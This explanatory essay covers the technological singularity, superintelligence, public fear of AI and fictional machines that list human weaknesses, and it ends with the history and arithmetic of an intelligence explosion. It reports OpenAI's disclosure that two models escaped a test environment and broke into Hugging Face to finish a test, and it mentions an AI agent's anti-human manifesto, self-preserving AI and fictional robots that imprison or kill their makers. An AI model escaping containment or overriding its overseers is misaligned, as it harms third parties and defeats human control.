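# Machines that list human weaknesses: the technological singularity and public fear of superior artificial minds

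## What the fear is about, and what the singularity is

In Isaac Asimov's 1941 short story "Reason", a robot tells the two engineers who have just assembled it that they are makeshift and that it is a finished product. It points out that their bodies are soft, they need food, and they lose consciousness every night.

A speech like this is a list of frailties, in which a machine, or a writer who compares people with machines, names human weaknesses and draws a conclusion from them. Readers in 1941 could take it as comedy, but the idea of a technological singularity makes that harder. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological growth escapes human control or prediction, usually because AI has begun to improve itself. Anyone who expects it has some reason to read the robot's speech as a forecast of how people will compare with machines, and perhaps of how machines will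 treat them.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which reports on four workshops that brought together more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others in 2017 and 2018, pairs four extreme hopes for AI with four extreme fears. The hope of freedom from work is paired with the fear of obsolescence, and the hope of powerful new means of defence with the fear of machines that enslave or destroy people. The other two fears are that people will lose their humanity in the pursuit of much longer lives, and that artificial companions will alienate them from one another. Obsolescence and enslavement depend on machines that outdo people, but even a mediocre chatbot could alienate someone by keeping them away from their friends. All four fears involve control. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the first workshop, identified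 control and its loss as a recurring motif in films about AI, and members of the public had raised the same theme in the Society's earlier discussions of machine learning.

### Superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but they do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

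Superintelligence without a qualifier means an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google's AlphaZero later played chess, Go and shogi better than any person. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to extend human thinking, classifies both as narrow superintelligences, which vastly outperform people in some domains and are useless outside them.

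Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, define superintelligence by a much higher standard than Bostrom did. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Because this standard compares the machine with an entire research field, a machine could surpass every individual human at every mental task and still fall short of it. They also insist that a superintelligence, unlike the godlike machines of some stories, would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligent system.

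### The singularity, and who says it has begun

The word "singularity" is much less settled. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction author who popularized the word, meant a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The futurist Ray Kurzweil added that people would merge with computers and so transcend their biology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses the word for the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to follow. The first is a failure of prediction, the second a change in what human beings are, and the third a speed that one could in principle measure.

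In most accounts, the singularity comes about through an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965. In mathematics, "singularity" has a stricter meaning. One example is a quantity that grows to infinity in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues note that people now apply the term to any rapid take-off of AI, including growth that would never produce a mathematical singularity.

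The term's looseness matters because prominent people announced in 2026 that the singularity had arrived. Elon Musk said so in January. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1st, but conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". In October Clark (2026) published *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, a speech to economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, adding that "we're in the early stages". In December Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Altman's two statements are consistent only if the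 word's meaning changed between them, and Sanders points out that it has no agreed measurable threshold.

So the announcements do not establish that the world has crossed a threshold, but the change behind them is real. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI put 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model online, addressing more than 370 unsolved problems. In the July interview, Altman expected the singularity to be "hugely positive", but in the December interview he wanted limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, because people may find it harder to control things they cannot understand.

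Asimov's story and Altman's podcasts are both narratives as scholars of the subject use the term. The Royal Society borrows its definition from literary theory, where a narrative is a collection of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts that tells a story. Fictional narratives about AI include novels and films. Non-fictional ones include news coverage, science communication and, by extension, an executive's forecast, so the question of how stories affect people covers newspapers as well as films. "Non-fictional" describes the genre and does not guarantee truth, since both kinds of narrative can be more or less plausible.

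### Surpassing, judging and acting

Popular accounts of superior machines tend to treat three claims as one: machines will surpass people, judge them inferior, and act on that judgement. The explanation of the singularity in Sanders similarly combines two claims, describing an AI that "rapidly outpaces human intelligence and develops a need for self-preservation". The need for self-preservation is a motive rather than an ability, so it requires a separate argument.

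Chess shows that a machine can surpass people without judging them, and can judge them without acting on that judgement. Deep Blue surpassed Kasparov at chess but had no opinion of him. Present-day chess software can review a game between two people and label their moves as mistakes or blunders. That is a judgement of human play, but the software does not stop anyone from playing. One can imagine a machine that excels at everything and judges nobody, or one that rates human reasoning as poor and still does what people ask. Bostrom's definition allows for the first, since it does not require a superintelligence to have experiences or attitudes.

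The last claim can also come true without the middle one, at least where the action is harmful. Days before Altman's July remarks, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, as reported by ABC News, the models had identified Hugging Face as a potential source of material they needed to complete the test. That explanation doesn't involve contempt for human beings.

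The robot's list of human frailties expresses the middle claim, the judgement. It is a poor warning sign, because a machine may be dangerous without ever producing such a list, or harmless even if it produces one every day.

### Threat, fear and anxiety

"Fear of AI" also covers more than one state of mind. Threat perception is the judgement that something could do harm. Fear is an emotion that may accompany that judgement. General anxiety is a broader tendency to worry that needs no particular object. Someone who has it may worry about AI as easily as about illness or crime.

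Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, built a questionnaire on the difference between the first two. They drew on appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories in which emotions arise from how a person evaluates a situation. People feel fear when a threat bears on their goals and they doubt that they can cope with it. If they feel able to cope, they may look for information or take precautions and feel little fear. For example, a tiger is less frightening in a zoo than in a forest, mostly because of the cage. The best-known model of this kind in health communication has had mixed results in tests, though researchers broadly agree that both threat and coping matter. Under appraisal theory, a loan applicant is unlikely to fear the bank's computer as such. Any fear would come from the applicant's assessment of what the computer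 might do to the application.

The scale has twelve statements about AI systems in a given area of life, three each on recognition, prediction, recommendation and decision-making. For instance, participants rated how threatening they found computer applications that "recommend a medical treatment", from 1 for "non-threatening" to 5 for "very threatening". Separately, they rated how strongly they felt "afraid", "frightened" and "anxious". The study ran in Germany in autumn 2019 with 891 members of an online panel. Each participant answered about one area, chosen at random from medical treatment, job recruitment and loans.

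An AI that detects diseases scored 1.84 on average, close to the bottom of the scale. One that recommends a treatment scored 2.30, and one that decides on the treatment scored 4.02. One that decides whom to hire scored highest, at 4.44. Kieslich and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that the loss of human autonomy explains the higher scores for AI that makes decisions. This fits the concern with control that the Royal Society's workshops had found.

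Participants who saw more threat also reported more fear, but the association was small for each of the four functions taken alone (standardized coefficients between about 0.13 and 0.20). The four threat ratings overlapped considerably, so their combined association with fear is larger than any one of these coefficients. Even so, threat ratings are a poor substitute for measuring fear, and if most people in a poll say they are "concerned" about AI, it doesn't follow that most are frightened.

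The scale has two weaknesses for this subject. One of its three items for fear is the word "anxious", so it does not cleanly separate fear of AI from a general tendency to worry. Also, none of its twelve statements mentions a machine that is superior to people, let alone one that despises them. An older American scale that Kieslich and colleagues set out to improve on doesn't mention one either, so someone can score high on either scale because of a mortgage or a job. The older scale's four items measure fear of robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work.

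### Three explanations, and what could tell them apart

If people do fear superior machines, the story of the contemptuous robot might create that fear, express an existing fear about work, status or powerful companies, or exaggerate a real danger. The Royal Society offers some support for each explanation. It warns that false fears can misdirect public debate and lead to unnecessary regulation. It also notes that the dispute over genetically modified crops became a "lightning rod" for wider worries about globalism, corporate control and the legacy of colonialism. Some workshop participants thought that fears about nuclear power had been partly helpful because they pushed the industry to build safety into its culture. More than one explanation can be true, and their importance can vary from person to person.

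Evidence on the first two comes from a few kinds of study, which support different conclusions. A survey can show how common a fear is and what correlates with it. For example, *Scary Robots* (Cave and colleagues, 2019) asked the British public how far they agreed with utopian and dystopian stories about AI. If science fiction viewers were more afraid in such a survey, the films might have frightened them, frightened people might seek out the films, or general anxiety might explain both.

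A randomized experiment removes that ambiguity. Researchers assign people at random to watch either a film about a hostile machine or something else, so a difference in fear that is too large to be luck must come from the film. The German study contains both designs. It randomly assigned participants to questions about medicine or recruitment, so the gap between those groups is an effect of the subject. It did not randomize how threatened participants felt, so the link between threat and fear remains a correlation, even though Kieslich and colleagues write that threat triggers fear. An experiment cannot easily measure the effect of a lifetime of exposure, because it tests one film on one evening, in people who have all heard of killer robots already.

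Interviews and group discussions are better at showing how a person gets from a film or a redundancy notice to a belief about machines, and they turn up reasons that no questionnaire had listed. They don't show how common those reasons are. People also can't reliably identify the causes of their own feelings, and someone who mentions *The Terminator* may be using a familiar image to describe a worry that began elsewhere. The Royal Society's workshops provide related evidence, since they collected specialists' considered opinions about the effects of stories but did not measure those effects.

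None of these methods can show whether the danger is real, because a fear can be accurate or mistaken whether or not it came from films and other stories. Answering that question requires studying the machines.

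## How fiction's machines argue that people are inferior

In "Reason", the engineers Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan are testing whether the robot QT-1, which they call Cutie, can run a space station that collects solar energy and beams it to Earth and other planets. In *Asimov and Reason*, a reading of the whole story, the podcaster Joel McKinnon describes Asimov's robot tales as puzzles about how a robot's built-in rules might fail. Here the trouble starts over where Cutie came from. Its memory goes back a week. Powell tells it that he and Donovan assembled it from parts, that a bright dot in the window is a world of three billion people, and that the station supplies that world with energy. Cutie has seen none of this and refuses to believe it, which is reasonable for a mind that has never been outside the station. It decides to work out the truth by reasoning from the one thing it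 is sure of, that it exists because it thinks.

### Cutie's argument

After two days of introspection, Cutie presents an argument that comes down to three lines:

1. Cutie is superior to Powell and Donovan.
2. No being can create another being superior to itself.
3. Therefore Powell and Donovan did not create Cutie.

Cutie lists human frailties to support its claim of superiority. It calls human material "soft and flabby" and points at Donovan's sandwich as an example of what people inefficiently oxidize for energy. People also fall into a coma at regular intervals, and the least change in temperature, air pressure, humidity or radiation impairs them. Cutie is made of strong metal, runs on electricity with almost no waste, never loses consciousness and copes easily with extreme conditions.

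The argument is valid, and the items on the list are more or less true. The mistake is the premise about creation, which Cutie calls self-evident and never defends. Powell and Donovan are a counterexample, and so is anyone who has built a crane. The premise sounds plausible only because "superior" is vague. People can obviously make things that are better than themselves in some respect, since a hammer is harder than the hand of the person who forged it. It is less obvious that they can make something better in every respect, but Cutie hasn't shown that it meets that standard. Its list compares the robot and the engineers as equipment for a job in space, where heat and radiation had made the work difficult for human crews.

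Cutie then uses the same premise to look for its real maker, who must be more powerful than itself. It settles on the station's energy converter, because everyone on board serves it, and names it the Master. Cutie says the Master first made people, the lowest type and the easiest to make, then gradually replaced them with robots, and finally made Cutie. The converter is a strange choice by the standards of the sandwich speech, because nothing in the story suggests that it is conscious.

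The engineers try to change Cutie's mind with evidence. They assemble a simple robot while Cutie watches, and Cutie replies that they only put together parts that the Master had created. They refer it to the library, but Cutie has already read every book and thinks the Master supplied them to satisfy human beings, who can't deduce the truth for themselves. Cutie uses the belief that the engineers are trying to test to interpret each piece of evidence. Powell complains that "you can prove anything you want by coldly logical reason" if you pick the right postulates.

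By the time an electron storm is about to cross the station's beam to Earth, Cutie has converted the other robots to worship of the Master, barred the engineers from the controls and put them under guard. If the beam strays by a hundredth of a millisecond of arc, it will burn hundreds of square miles. Powell and Donovan watch the storm from their quarters, certain that Cutie, which doesn't believe Earth exists, is about to destroy part of it. Afterwards Cutie brings them the day's readings, and Powell sees that it held the beam steady to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond, a hundred times more precisely than safety required. Cutie doesn't understand why Powell is so pleased, because it kept the dials at equilibrium in the belief that the Master wished it.

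Powell explains this by the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov's engineers build into every robot. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Cutie could hold the beam better than the engineers, so the First Law required it to keep them away from the controls, whatever it believed its reasons were. "Then what's the difference what he believes?" Powell asks. He is so satisfied that he proposes sending new robots to the station to learn the cult from Cutie before they take over other stations.

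Powell's explanation has gaps. It doesn't account for the twenty simpler robots who kneel to the Master and could hardly have worked out that doing so protects Earth. Cutie also believes that the engineers are leaving for their "dissolution", and it lets them go, although the First Law forbids it to stand by while people come to harm. Powell arrives at his theory only after the storm has passed. Until he saw the graph, he couldn't tell whether a robot that despised his reasoning would still protect Earth, and the list of frailties didn't help him. The outcome depended on the Laws, and real engineers have nothing like them. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls them "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and adds that if they worked perfectly there would be no story.

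### Bodily, mental and moral charges

Such lists predate Asimov and have become much angrier since. They differ mostly in the kind of weakness they name. The machines accuse people of having fragile or inefficient bodies (a bodily charge), slow or irrational minds (a mental charge), or cruel, greedy or otherwise bad conduct (a moral charge). The sandwich speech consists of bodily charges. Cutie later adds a mental one, telling the engineers that they have "poor reasoning faculties". It comes closest to a moral charge when it whispers "Sacrilege" after Donovan curses the Master and spits at one of the station's machines.

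The English novelist Samuel Butler had made the complaint about sleep almost seventy years earlier, in *Erewhon or, Over the Range* (1872). In the novel, a traveller finds a country that has abolished its machinery and translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The Erewhonian professor who wrote it points out that a machine stays alert when a man is weary, keeps a clear head when he is dull, and goes on working when he has to sleep. He wants his readers to destroy machines before they develop any further. The Erewhonians scrapped everything invented in the previous 271 years.

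*Golem XIV*, which the Polish writer Stanisław Lem published in parts between 1973 and 1981, contains the most elaborate criticism of the human body. Golem is a military supercomputer that loses interest in strategy and lectures to scientists instead. Its first lecture is about human beings and starts from their biology. Golem argues that organisms exist to carry the genetic code from one generation to the next, so even a botched design persists if it lasts long enough to reproduce. It concludes that evolution's designs have got worse over time. Golem also extends Cutie's objection to the sandwich to all animals, ranking them below the simplest organisms because animals have to burn other organisms for fuel, while the simplest live directly on sunlight.

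Golem also argues in its lecture that human reason is a by-product of evolution, and that people have used it largely to invent flattering explanations of their own importance. It tells them that they will eventually have to choose between remaining as they are and following reason wherever it leads, which would mean ceasing to be human. Golem offers this as advice and does nothing to enforce it.

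In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", the Robots' case against people is about work. An island factory sells the Robots, who are artificial people, by the thousand as labourers and soldiers. After a Robot named Radius smashes some statues and faces destruction in the stamping mill, Helena, the factory director's wife, asks him why he hates people. He answers that they are weaker and less skilful than the Robots, who can do everything, and that people only give orders and "do nothing but talk". He says he wants no master, then says he wants to be "master over people". Soon afterwards, the first international organization of Robots issues a manifesto that describes man as a parasite and orders the Robots to kill all mankind and then return to work.

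Radius measures people by what they produce, as the factory has always measured Robots. When the Robots storm the island, he spares only the builder Alquist, because Alquist "works with his hands like the Robots". Events in the epilogue prove him wrong. The machines produce shapeless lumps instead of new Robots, and eight million Robots have died within the year. Nobody alive knows the formula, because Helena burned it, so the Robots have to beg Alquist, the last man on Earth, for the secret of life.

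Butler had put together a purely moral list in 1863, in a letter signed "Cellarius" that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed as *Darwin Among the Machines*. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier, and Butler applied its ideas to levers, clocks and steam engines. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, and that people were creating their own successors and would in time find themselves "the inferior race". He lists human vices and miseries that the machines will lack, including jealousy, avarice, impure desires and a guilty conscience. He borrows some of the miseries from Hamlet's "To be, or not to be".

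The best-known moral charge against humanity in film comes from Agent Smith in *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines draw energy from human bodies while a simulated world occupies the people's minds. Smith, a program that polices the simulation, tells a captured rebel that every other mammal reaches a balance with its surroundings, whereas people multiply until they have used up everything and then move on. He compares them to a virus and calls them "a disease, a cancer of this planet". (An AI agent made a similar complaint about human greed in a manifesto it posted in 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.) Smith is wrong about other mammals, which have no instinct for balance, as the rabbits that settlers released in Australia showed. Hunger, disease or predators usually keep their numbers down. The machines' own use of human bodies also weakens his complaint about exploitation.

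How harshly the machines would treat people depends partly on the weakness they allege. If people are physically unsuited to a job, somebody else should do it, so Cutie offers Powell and Donovan food, clothing and shelter for as long as they last, provided they stay out of the control room. If people reason badly, they should perhaps not be in charge. Smith finds people morally inferior and describes the machines as a cure. But this pattern doesn't always hold. Butler's machines are morally superior to people, yet he expects them to be kind, because they will depend on people as people depend on their livestock. He expects people to be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well fed and better off than they were in the wild.

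To get from a list of human weaknesses to the conclusion that people should obey or die, the speaker needs a further principle about how the strong may treat the weak. Butler takes this principle from how people treat animals, and Radius takes it from how people treat each other. When Alquist asks the Robots why they destroyed humanity, Radius replies that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be like human beings, and tells him to "read history."

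### Contempt, hatred and goodwill

Cutie says it speaks "in no spirit of contempt", and its behavior partly supports this. It puts an arm around Powell's shoulder, tells the engineers it likes them, and is sorry to see them go. But it condescends to them, which Donovan finds harder to bear than a fight. "He's pensioning us off," he shouts. "It's humiliating."

In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the computers that rival powers built to run a world war merge into a single mind called AM. It kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it tortures for 109 years. AM makes a famous speech about how much it hates them, but it doesn't list their weaknesses. It resents that its makers gave it a mind and nothing to do with it except wage war, and that it can't move about, create anything or escape. AM keeps the five alive because it would have nobody left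 to punish if they died, while a machine that merely looked down on them would have had no reason to keep them. At the end, two of the survivors, Ted and Ellen, kill the other three out of mercy. Ted then kills Ellen, and AM makes sure that he can never kill himself.

A machine can both consider itself superior to people and hate them. In *R.U.R.*, Dr. Gall, the scientist who altered the character of a few hundred Robots, says that they know they are superior and hate everything human. He changed them at the request of Helena, who believed that if the Robots were a little more human, they would understand people and could not hate them. "Nobody can hate man more than man," her husband tells her. The factory's accountant gives Gall's confession little weight because there is only one altered Robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the sheer number of Robots, and ultimately the customers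 who kept ordering more.

Agent Smith is closer to AM than to Cutie. He takes out his earpiece before confiding in his prisoner, says he can't stand the smell of the Matrix, and wants the rebels' codes so he can leave. His list of human faults is a private outburst, and the machines that built the Matrix may not share his feelings about the people in it.

Machines can also do harm with good intentions. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) exist to serve people and guard them from harm. They consider humans fragile, so they take away people's tools, forbid them to drive, and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. Here the charge that human bodies are weak becomes a reason for kindness, and that kindness deprives people of their freedom. Butler's domesticated humans are in much the same position, although he describes it more cheerfully.

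Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the expectation that a created being will turn on its creator, and he was tired of plots that depended on it. He thought of robots as industrial products that engineers would fit with safeguards, just as they fit a knife with a handle. His story "Reason" misleads both its characters and its readers into expecting such a betrayal. The robot Cutie disobeys, preaches, imprisons its makers and tells them that they have outlived their function, but then it does exactly the job they built it for.

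### What the writers were aiming at

Butler wrote in his preface to the revised edition of *Erewhon* that the newspaper letter was the first part of the book he wrote. Some reviewers thought the chapters on machines were meant to make Darwin look absurd. In the preface to the second edition, Butler said nothing was further from his intention and offered the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He declined to name the book he had in mind, which scholars identify as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler. On that account, the professor's list shows how far someone can get with a bad argument.

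Butler's 1863 letter is hard to take entirely as a joke. He ends it by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already slaves. Nobody could refute this argument, because it counts any refusal to smash the machines as proof of slavery. But Butler had noticed something real about dependence. People build each improvement because it is useful, and more and more of them spend their lives tending the machines. In his account, machines can gain the upper hand without having any intentions, because people build and tend them out of self-interest.

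Čapek complained for years that audiences had misunderstood him. His Robots are made of flesh, which the factory produces from a chemical substitute for living matter. In 1935, after reading about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world, he wrote a newspaper column, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, protesting against the tin men that had replaced his Robots. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people or rebel, which he thought either overvalued machines or insulted life. He said that he had meant to attack the "mechanical superstition of our times" and that he considered it an honour to have lost.

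Others have found several targets in the play. At a public debate in a London theatre in June 1923, G. K. Chesterton assumed that the play was about industry and capitalism, as The Spectator (1923) reported. Čapek answered the London critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's guide to *R.U.R.* John M. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, reads the play as an attack on the efficiency movement of the years around the First World War, which judged workers by their output. A Robot does the work of two and a half men, so by that measure people are already inferior before the revolt begins. The novelist Ivan Klíma, in *Čapek’s Modern Apocalypse*, thinks that Čapek was warning against grand plans to remake the world. The factory's director wants to free mankind from labour and turn it into an aristocracy, but Alquist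 would rather lay one brick than pursue such a plan.

The text supports all of these readings to some degree. Alquist blames profit and progress together, and the director insists that he never worked for the shareholders' dividends. In each reading, people are at fault, and Radius learned his contempt from them. According to the guide at Seton Hill, the English translator, Paul Selver, merged two Robot characters into one, so Radius had more to say in London and New York than in Prague.

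The target of "Reason" is easier to see. Cutie founds a religion on a false premise and pities anyone who doubts it, and McKinnon remarks with heavy irony that human beings would never do such a thing. *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, a set of course notes from UNC Charlotte, compares Cutie's reasoning, that it is better and should therefore give the orders, with that of people who believe in American exceptionalism. The notes present this as one interpretation among many. It fits the speech well, because people have long used lists like Cutie's to justify ruling over animals and one another, and Asimov has a robot use one against two human beings.

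Lem used Golem to attack the belief that evolution was working towards human beings. A machine suits this purpose because it has no pride in being human. Ellison wrote during the Cold War about computers that governments had built for killing, and AM's cruelty in a sense continues that work. In *The Matrix*, the villain makes a complaint that many environmentalists make about industrial society, so viewers can recognize some truth in it without wanting him to win.

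### How common these fears are in fiction

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) examines 300 fictional and non-fictional works, which give a better picture of what stories about AI are usually like than a handful of famous ones can. It sorts its findings into four pairs of hopes and fears, which the Royal Society's report also uses: immortality and inhumanity, ease and obsolescence, gratification and alienation, and dominance and uprising. Here too, control connects each hope with its fear. An army of machines, for example, gives its owner dominance until it stops obeying and becomes an uprising.

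*R.U.R.* follows two of the pairs in order, ease and obsolescence, then dominance and uprising. The Robots bring ease, and people become superfluous and stop having children. Governments arm the Robots to dominate rebels and rivals, and the Robots use the weapons to rise up. "Reason" is a story of obsolescence in which the uprising turns out to be harmless. Butler's letter is also about obsolescence, but in it humans rise up against the machines. Lists of human frailties belong mainly with the fears of obsolescence and uprising, the ones that depend on machines outdoing people.

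Cave and Dihal's survey shows that the same few hopes and fears recur across a large body of work. The four fears it classifies are not necessarily equally common, so the share of works containing an uprising may not be a quarter. Two other descriptions suggest that negative portrayals are more common than positive ones, though neither gives a count. Beth Singler, a colleague of Dihal's on the Cambridge project, says that "the big problem with AI in fiction is dystopia". *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), a paper against inflated claims about AI, likewise describes media portrayals as leaning towards robots that threaten mankind.

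Counting the friendly and hostile robots in popular films would give firmer numbers, but some are hard to classify. Cutie imprisons two people and saves many others. Radius leads a massacre, but the same play ends with two Robots who fall in love and whom Alquist blesses as a new Adam and Eve. A film with one murderous machine and one loyal one could be classified as a story of menace or of friendship, depending on the rules used. Any sample of highly rated films also reflects the raters' taste.

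Even a perfect count of these works would not show how audiences reacted to them. It would give an obscure novel the same weight as *The Matrix* unless the researchers adjusted for audience size, and only studies of audiences could show whether people were frightened, amused or thinking about something else. Their reactions are hard to guess from the work itself. Čapek intended *R.U.R.* as an attack on the worship of machines, but Chesterton read it as being about capitalism, and much of the world remembered it as a story about metal men.

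## How the singularity argument turns superiority into a forecast

A novelist can simply declare a machine superior to people. From the 1950s on, several mathematicians tried to explain how real machines might become superior, and some predicted when it would happen.

### From Turing's talk to Kurzweil's merger

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. This was one of the first forecasts of its kind from a computer scientist, and it includes a short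 list of human weaknesses written by a human.

In another BBC talk that year, Turing called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it, if it came at all, within the next millennium. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes those words against later writers who suggested that such computers would arrive soon.

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about how technology was changing people's lives faster and faster. This seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage doesn't mention intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. In his own 1955 Fortune essay, *Can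 We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann wrote about a different limit. He argued that industry had been able to expand safely because it always had more territory available, and that the Earth was running out of room.

Ulam was paraphrasing, so nobody knows how much of the wording is von Neumann's. Both men knew that in mathematics an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If they meant the term in that sense, the phrase is about unpredictability, not unlimited growth. Ulam also mentions that von Neumann forecast the events leading up to the Second World War remarkably well, then expected another calamity almost immediately after it, which didn't come.

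I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, supplied the mechanism. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, Good described it in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

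Irving John Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* omits this condition, which makes the sentence sound like a promise. Good began the paper hopefully, saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. James Barrat recounts in his book *Our Final Invention* that by 1998 Good suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

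Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's term "singularity". Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive: computers might become intelligent in their own right, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become linked to computers closely enough to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and he thought that without it people would only get more technical riches than they could absorb.

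Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and dated the singularity to 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He argues largely from long-run trends, above all the exponential fall in the price of computing, and less from the idea of a single machine that rewrites itself. He expects people to have merged with their machines by 2045, so they would not be left behind.

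### How Vinge's forecast has fared

In the summary of his paper, Vinge predicts that humans will have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. He later gives specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

The thirty years ended in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. No machine of that time outperformed the best human brains in almost every field, so on a plain reading the forecast failed. One could argue that Vinge predicted only the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the chips and methods of 2023 may have been sufficient but nobody had put them together properly. That defence is hard to test and could be used for almost any date.

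The wider window has not yet ended, and in December 2026 it looks much more plausible than it did a decade ago. Machines now solve hundreds of research problems in mathematics, though they still fail at some work that human researchers can do. Good's deadline passed in 2000, and Turing's is more than nine centuries away.

Vinge also described the signs that no singularity was coming. Hardware would improve more and more slowly because people could not automate its increasingly complex design. People would have very powerful machines that never "woke up", in what might look like a golden age. Instead, the computing power that companies use to train AI has kept growing. Vinge was less successful in judging the quickest route to a singularity. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building AI, and recommended teams of people and computers at chess tournaments.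 Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little.

### The arithmetic of an explosion

Good's argument establishes that each machine could design a better one, but not how long that would take, and the forecast of a singularity depends on the timing.

If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times in years are 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 4. The first ten redesigns take about 3 years and 364 days, and in this model, an endless number would fit into four years. If each redesign instead takes 20 per cent longer than the last, because the easy improvements went first, the first ten take almost 52 years and the eleventh takes more than 12, so the machines keep improving without an intelligence explosion.

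The size of the improvements matters too. If each redesign adds only half as much ability as the previous one, the total gain is finite even if the redesigns never end. An explosion requires redesigns that come quickly and keep producing worthwhile gains.

A standard way to write this down treats intelligence as a quantity *I* that grows at a rate depending on its own level:

dI/dt = kI^p

Here *k* sets the overall speed, and *p* measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. If *p* is 1, doubling the intelligence doubles the rate of improvement, which gives ordinary exponential growth, like money at compound interest. If *p* is below 1, doubling the intelligence less than doubles the rate, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date.

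For *p* = 2, the solution is I = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t), where I₀ is the starting level. If *k* is 0.1 a year and I₀ is 1, the denominator reaches zero after ten years. The table compares this with two weaker kinds of feedback, using the same *k* and starting level.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

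After two years the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart, even though one of them reaches infinity eight years later. The date is also very sensitive to *p*. Lowering *p* from 2 to 1.1 moves it from ten years away to a hundred.

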